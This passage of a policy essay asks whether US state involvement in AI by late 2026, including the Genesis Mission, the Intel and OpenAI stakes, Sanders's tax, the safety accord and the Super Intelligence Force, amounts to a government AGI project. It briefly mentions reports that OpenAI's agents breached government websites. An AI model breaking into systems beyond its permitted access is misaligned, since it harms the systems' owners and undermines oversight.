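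The data centers now under construction do little to change this. Epoch AI projects that the New Mexico site will have the equivalent of 5.1 million H100s at the end of 2028, less than a fifth of what Berg and Ho's project would have a year earlier. The Ohio campus would use more power than their project if OpenAI and SoftBank finish it, but even the first phase may not open until 2028.

The estimate could easily be too high. A war over Taiwan might give the government a reason to start the project while cutting off its supply of chips. Large purchases would also push up prices. Developers usually work up to a huge training run through smaller tests, which take time however many chips they have.

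### Where the private money comes from

At first, the big technology companies could pay for data centers with cash from their existing businesses. In the first nine months of 2025, the four companies' operations brought in $401.7 billion in cash, and they invested $257.4 billion. A year later, operating cash had risen to $498 billion, but investment was almost as high. Alphabet and Meta stopped buying back their own shares, on which they had spent more than $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

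AI does bring in revenue, though it's hard to separate from other cloud revenue. Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39 percent in a year, to $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Finance.ua. But Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were together $45.2 billion short of the cash they needed for their operations and investments that quarter. Of the four companies, only Microsoft had cash left over.

The companies have borrowed to make up the difference. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Oracle also raised $20 billion in November, half from shares and half from debt, and said its contract with OpenAI was now fully funded.

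SoftBank has taken more complicated risks. It raised $56.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, partly to repay older debts, Observer reports. It borrowed against its shares in the chip designer Arm, used its Intel shares to get cash in advance, and took out a $10 billion loan tied to the value of OpenAI's shares. If that value falls far enough, SoftBank may have to provide more collateral or repay the loan early. By SoftBank's own measure, its debt was 15.9 percent of the value of its holdings, well below its normal limit of 25 percent, but that figure depends partly on what investors think OpenAI is worth.

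Suppliers are also helping to pay. In July 2026, The Straits Times reported that Nvidia was negotiating to guarantee $250 billion of financing for OpenAI's Ohio campus. The guarantee would help OpenAI get the lease and would secure years of demand for Nvidia's chips.

In the central case of a Brookings paper described in EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026), the United States spends $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure from 2025 through 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of GDP. Private investors have so far paid for about 2 percent of GDP, which doesn't prove that they could or would pay nearly twice that for years.

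### The dispute over a federal backstop

Some people doubt that the financing will stay private. On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that the government might provide a "backstop" for the company's purchases of chips. Under such a guarantee, lenders could charge lower interest because the government would repay them if OpenAI couldn't.

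Friar took this back within hours, saying that OpenAI wasn't seeking a government backstop and that she had used the wrong word. The next day David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. He argued that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that others would replace any that failed. Altman then wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers. At the time, the company had about $20 billion a year in revenue and planned to spend $1.4 trillion over eight years.

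But OpenAI had asked for other kinds of public help. In a letter to the White House that October, it proposed extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, and asked for loans and guarantees for companies that make grid equipment. These measures would have cost taxpayers money without making them responsible for OpenAI's debts. There is no public record of a federal guarantee for the company as of late 2026.

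Sacks's argument works well if one developer fails because of its own mistakes, but less well if investors lose confidence in AI generally, because the developers depend on many of the same lenders and suppliers. Nvidia's proposed guarantee of OpenAI's payments, for example, would most likely be needed when demand for AI was weak and Nvidia was selling fewer chips. The government might then feel it had to step in to protect the wider economy, as it did for banks and carmakers in 2008, whatever officials had said beforehand.

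But the large technology companies could probably absorb a lot of losses first, because they are still very profitable and could stop building new data centers. Their shareholders also bear much of the risk. The four companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after their results in October 2026, according to Finance.ua, and none of them needed a government rescue.

A federal guarantee wouldn't by itself create a government AGI project, because OpenAI could still decide what to build. But the government could demand control in return, as it did when it rescued Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The state might then gain power over AI developers because private money had run out, much as in the 2020 argument. However, the money would probably have run out because AI had disappointed investors, and a government that was also disappointed would have little reason to race for AGI.

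## State involvement in 2025 and 2026 without a takeover

Unlike Stargate, the Genesis Mission is a government program. President Trump created it by executive order on November 24, 2025, and the Department of Energy runs it. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, according to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. The mission is the obvious candidate for a publicly known U.S. government AGI project, if one exists.

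Other federal actions are weaker candidates for a government AGI project. By December 2026 the federal government had bought about a tenth of Intel, reportedly discussed owning part of OpenAI, signed a safety accord with leading AI companies and set up a "Super Intelligence Force".

### What the Genesis Mission is for

The order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025) begins by describing a race for "global technology dominance" in AI, but its instructions are about laboratories and data. It requires the energy secretary to build an "American Science and Security Platform" around the national laboratories' supercomputers. LawAI lists the other parts of the platform as secure cloud networks, public and private datasets, AI models trained for science, and automated laboratories.

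The White House wants the platform to work as a closed loop in which a model proposes an experiment, an automated laboratory runs it, and the model uses the results to propose the next one. According to Tech Policy Press, the order names six priority fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors.

McKenzie (2025) reported at the launch that the department's stated goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and the mission's director, says the country spends $1 trillion a year on research and development and wants twice as much from it. There is no agreed measure of scientific productivity, so it will be hard to tell whether he succeeds. At an event described in MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, he and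 the directors of two national laboratories declined to define success as a single achievement of the kind the Manhattan Project and Apollo each had.

The funding is also far below the scale of the Manhattan Project. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Even if they spent it all in one year, it would be less than 4 percent of the $132 billion needed to match the Manhattan Project's peak. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spend $5 billion on data centers and other long-lived assets about every two and a half days.

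Some of the $5 billion may not be new money, though Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. In November 2026, a Senate committee's draft allowed about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. The two amounts are not directly comparable, but they suggest how far apart the White House and Congress were. A stopgap law kept the department at its 2026 funding levels until December 11.

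Industry has promised another $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other help, and about 70 organizations have joined the mission's consortium. The promised access to models is some evidence that the government is not building its own AGI, although a government that was doing so might also borrow companies' models at first.

Gil's office received more than 5,000 proposals and has started 297 projects across all 50 states, in fields such as energy, space, health and national security. This is a sensible way to support science and win over Congress, but Berg and Ho imagined nearly the opposite, with the government putting the country's AI chips into one training run. The teams usually keep their inventions and the government gets rights to use them, whereas DuPont had to hand over all its patent rights in 1942.

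The state makes the main decisions in Genesis and provides most of the cash. It chose the fields and selects the projects. But Genesis isn't a government AGI project, because its goal is not to build AGI. It could make one easier to start later, since the Department of Energy is gaining experience with large AI systems and building ties with the companies that make them. China's computing network could have the same effect. Neither government has said that this is the purpose.

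The mission's vocabulary has recently become misleading. In October 2026, the Department of Energy announced 18 more awards in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Nine days earlier, Trump had ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" wherever the law allows, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The new wording doesn't mean the department has begun to build AI much smarter than humans, so finding "superintelligence" in federal documents is no longer good evidence for Aschenbrenner's forecast.

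### Shares in Intel and other companies

In August 2025 Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. Days later, Trump announced that the government would take about 10 percent of the company, an idea he said he had suggested to Tan, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The government paid up to $8.9 billion, using money it had already promised to Intel. It received no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

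Intel makes chips and is not a frontier developer, so even full ownership would not have given the government an AGI project. The stake is still a precedent, because it shows that the government can become a large shareholder in a technology company within weeks and without a new law. By the time of the CBS report, the government owned stakes in 41 companies, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Tad DeHaven, a Cato analyst, points out that Congress did not approve these investments. It did approve the 2008 bank rescues, according to CBS News.

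A larger stake in a company doesn't necessarily bring more control. The U.S. government has a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets it veto some corporate decisions. This probably gives it more control than its 10% stake in Intel, which comes without a board seat.

The government can also influence a company in which it owns no shares. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reports that Nvidia's board removed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026 over alleged misconduct and reinstated him less than two weeks later. Trump had campaigned for his return, and CBS News calls the White House's role instrumental. Sen's *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia?* reports that Huang denied Trump had pressured the directors but acknowledged that the administration had given them assurances. Trump said publicly only afterwards that perhaps the government should own part of Nvidia.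 If the White House did sway the board, it had more say over who runs Nvidia than the government's 10 percent stake in Intel formally gives it there.

### Five percent of OpenAI, or half of everyone

In June 2026, Trump began talking about AI companies "giving back something to the public". In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5 percent of its shares, according to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, that stake would have been worth $42.6 billion. Mint reports that Altman also wanted other leading AI companies to put similar stakes into a government-run fund. Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

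Trump told TIME in an interview published on October 1 that he would not nationalize the frontier developers. When the interviewers asked why the government didn't take shares in them, as it had with Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). No agreement for a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic is publicly known as of December 2026.

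With a 5 percent stake, the government would own less of OpenAI than SoftBank, which has about 13 percent and does not decide what OpenAI trains. The public would not gain much either. The stake would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 per person, though Trump said that Americans would become "very rich".

OpenAI might gain more from a government stake than the government would. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) describes a small public stake as possible political insurance, since it could cost a company less than harsh regulation or an antitrust case. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the conflict between owning a company and regulating it. A government that loses money when OpenAI's shares fall has a reason not to delay the company's next model. So a small stake, which many people call nationalization,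 might leave the state with less control over AI than it had before.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont went much further, proposing a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, which they would pay in shares to a government-run fund. The government would get voting shares, board seats and the power to block decisions it thought would harm citizens. According to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future*, he argued that companies built AI from books, art, code and conversations that belong in some sense to everyone.

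If a company with 100 shares issued 50 new ones to the fund, the government would own only a third of the company. To give the government half, the company would have to issue 100 new shares, halving existing shareholders' stakes. The other descriptions of the plan assume that the government ends up with half.

With half of the votes, just short of a majority, the government would be by far the largest shareholder in most of these companies and would need very few allies to choose the directors. Its veto would let it stop a company from releasing a model, but not make the company train one.

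Sanders's plan would therefore come close to a government AGI project if officials used their votes to steer the companies toward AGI. If they mostly used the veto to hold the companies back, the state would own half of the industry without a project to build anything. The summary suggests that Sanders cares most about who benefits from AI and who controls it, and he seems in no hurry to reach AGI.

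The plan would need an act of Congress. Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, but Trump could veto the bill, and some Democrats might not support it. DeHaven's comments in the CBS report suggest that the new Congress will instead investigate the stakes the government already has.

Reason objects that the plan requires politicians to know which companies will matter, and cites Facebook as a warning. In 2019 Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted to treat large technology platforms as utilities, but the share of American teenagers using Facebook fell from 71 percent in 2014–15 to 32 percent in 2022 without any such law. This is a good argument against locking in today's market leaders, but a weaker one against a fund that holds shares in all the large companies, because the fund would lose on some and gain on others.

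### The accord and the Force

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control:

1. It will monitor what its models can do, particularly in hacking, biology and chemistry, and make sure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team will check that this monitoring works.
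3. An outside auditor or evaluator will check it independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The "super intelligence" safety accord signed by Trump and six AI companies creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet to agree on standards among themselves.

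The accord gives the government no power over what the companies build. In one respect, it gives officials less power than they had under President Biden's 2023 order, which required developers to report their safety tests to the Commerce Department. Under the accord, auditors' findings go to a committee of the company's own board. Developers can still choose to show the government a new model through the voluntary process that Trump set up in June. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

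Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it alongside the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, and the head of the federal personnel office. According to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, their task is to coordinate the federal government's efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence".

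The Force is a committee. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, it will not work as a research laboratory and has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role. The deadline is therefore about February 1, 2027. The Force will also review how companies and agencies report AI-related hacks and other incidents, and how the government could use its existing legal powers to respond better.

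Committees sometimes come before projects, as one did before the Manhattan Project. Clayton has also told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", which sounds like an argument for a race. But in his announcement, Trump assumes that America is already leading because of its companies. An official who believes this could easily conclude that the government should help those companies and otherwise leave them alone.

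The government's steps that autumn mostly concerned law enforcement. In a memorandum dated October 13 and released on November 5, the attorney general created a Super Intelligence Task Force inside the Justice Department. The task force organizes criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommends which ones to prioritize, writes guidance for prosecutors and deals with Clayton's Force on the department's behalf, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. It can also ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an investigation or bring charges in a matter involving AI.

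This fits what Trump told TIME in the same interview. According to Anews' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026), he said "I have a guardrail" and named the Justice Department. Prosecutors act after somebody has broken the law, so they don't normally decide what a company builds, but they could still give the White House some leverage. When asked about reports that OpenAI's agents had breached government websites, Trump said the companies could face penalties that would not be "acceptable to them".

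MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* quotes Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying that AI development "will continue to be powered by American innovators", which gives some indication of who the government expects to develop AI.

### The four questions applied

| Case | Who makes the main decisions? | Who owns the assets? | Who pays? | Is AGI the stated goal? |
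|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | The state | The state owns the laboratories; teams usually keep their inventions | Mostly the state, with computing and model access from companies | No, the goal is faster science |
| Intel stake | The company | The company, with about 10% of its shares held by the state | Both | No, the goal is American chipmaking |
| 5% of OpenAI (reported talks) | The company | The company, with a small public share | Private investors and customers | Yes, for OpenAI |
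| Sanders's tax (proposal) | Company and state together; the state could block decisions | The companies, with up to half of their shares in a public fund | Mainly private investors and customers | Yes for some of the companies, but not for the plan |
| White House accord | The companies | The companies | The companies | Yes for some signatories, but the accord is about safety |
| Super Intelligence Force | The companies; the Force advises and coordinates | The companies | The state pays only for the Force's own work | No, the goal is to keep the US ahead in AI |

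None of these cases combines state control with the goal of building AGI. The government runs Genesis for other purposes, and it doesn't run OpenAI, which is trying to build AGI. Sanders's proposed tax could combine state control with that goal.

### Who should own AGI?

In March 2026, while the Pentagon and Anthropic were in dispute, Sam Altman said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". He added that he didn't know, and that it didn't seem very likely "on the current trajectory".

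Altman tentatively favored a government project, although he has more to lose from one than almost anyone. He risked little by saying so, since he didn't expect it to happen. The journalist Casey Newton thought that Altman did not want the government to nationalize AI companies, at least not yet. Altman's reported offer four months later was for 5 percent.

Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, warned that nationalization would follow if Silicon Valley took away white-collar jobs while refusing to work with the military. Elon Musk called this a good point. In this scenario, the government would act because voters and generals were angry with the companies, whether or not it believed AGI was near. Palantir sells software to the military, so Karp benefits if other companies take the warning seriously.

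In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) says the government should take over the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few very rich men, and says that taking it from them is a question of sovereignty. He cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and he expects the companies to destroy office jobs. Some readers of an earlier column thought he wanted a bailout, and one of them pointed him to France, which paid large sums for the companies it nationalized in the 1980s.

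Ackerman says that outsiders can't tell whether the companies are building an extinction machine or committing fraud, and suggests that it may be both. If the danger is real, private ownership is hard to defend by saying that competition is healthy, as it would be for nuclear weapons. If the companies are exaggerating, the government would be taking over a risky business with enormous bills, even if it got the shares for free.

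He also names the Defense Production Act as the "lever of victory", which seems to overstate the powers it gives the government. The original 1950 act allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for private property it takes, so seizing companies without compensation would face a serious challenge even if Congress approved.

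Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, opposes every version of public ownership. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he distinguishes "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, from a "soft" kind that includes equity stakes and profit-sharing. He thinks both rest on the belief that AI is too important to leave to competition. In his view, people find out what works in a market because many companies try different things, and if the government owned part of the industry, officials would end up choosing which companies and techniques to support. He would rather the government use broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

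DARPA's failed bet on expert systems in the 1980s supports part of his argument. Researchers elsewhere were free to keep working on neural networks, but they might not have had that freedom if the government had controlled the whole field.

Thierer's argument is much weaker against a small, non-voting stake. He says all these proposals involve government control of the technology, but a fund that owns 5 percent of OpenAI and can't vote has no formal say over the technology. DeHaven has a better objection to that fund, which is that a regulator shouldn't have a financial stake in one of the companies it regulates.

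Thierer and Ackerman disagree most deeply about what AI is. Thierer treats it as a product and so sees slower development as a drawback, but someone who thinks AI could kill everyone might see slower development as the main benefit of a takeover.

### Has nationalization already begun?

Kalash agrees that governments in most democracies are unlikely to seize OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. But he argues that nationalization usually begins with smaller steps, such as buying shares in AI companies, subsidizing them, becoming a customer they depend on, controlling their exports or blocking their deals on security grounds. By this definition, he argues, it has already begun. He points to the Intel stake and the OpenAI talks, and to India, where the government could take a small stake in the AI company Sarvam in return for public support.

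Kalash's facts are mostly right, but the definition is too broad to be useful. In 2018, Ian Hogarth listed subsidies, direct investment, government purchases and blocked takeovers as separate steps that states could take, with nationalization last. Governments had been taking the other steps for years, so by Kalash's definition nationalization was already under way when Hogarth wrote his list. Boeing and Lockheed Martin would also count as partly nationalized, since they depend on government orders and need permission to export weapons.

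A definition like this makes the old prediction impossible to refute. Governments were almost certain to subsidize AI, buy it and restrict some exports whether or not they were going to take over the developers, so these actions shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how likely a takeover is. Stronger evidence would be an action that a state would rarely take without wanting control, such as appointing most of a developer's directors.

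The word "begun" also suggests that state involvement will go further. But the Trump administration has dropped some measures of this kind, including Biden's requirement to report large training runs and his plan for nearly worldwide export licensing. Later measures may last longer, but governments can reverse those too.

If every government followed Kalash's recommendations, there would be much more nationalization as he defines it, but hardly any more state control over AI. He wants public stakes to sit in a separate fund with limited or suspended voting rights, and wants governments to avoid board seats or give them to independent trustees. He would also forbid the state to use its shares to direct what models say.

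People also use "soft nationalization" to mean different things. A non-voting 5 percent stake in OpenAI would count under Thierer's definition but hardly under Cheng and Katzke's, which is about growing government control. Biden's reporting requirement was one of the mildest measures on Cheng and Katzke's scale, but it falls outside Thierer's definition because it involved neither shares nor profits.

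By late 2026 the state had not taken over any of the main decisions about developing frontier models. Developers still chose what to train, set their own schedules, decided how much to spend and judged whether the result was good enough. The state had some influence over all of these decisions through chip exports, military contracts and the threat of prosecution. The decision to release a model is the one most likely to pass to the state first. Developers can already show the government a new model before releasing it, but they don't have to. If Congress made this step compulsory and let officials refuse permission, that decision would pass to the state, even if the government owned no shares in the developers.
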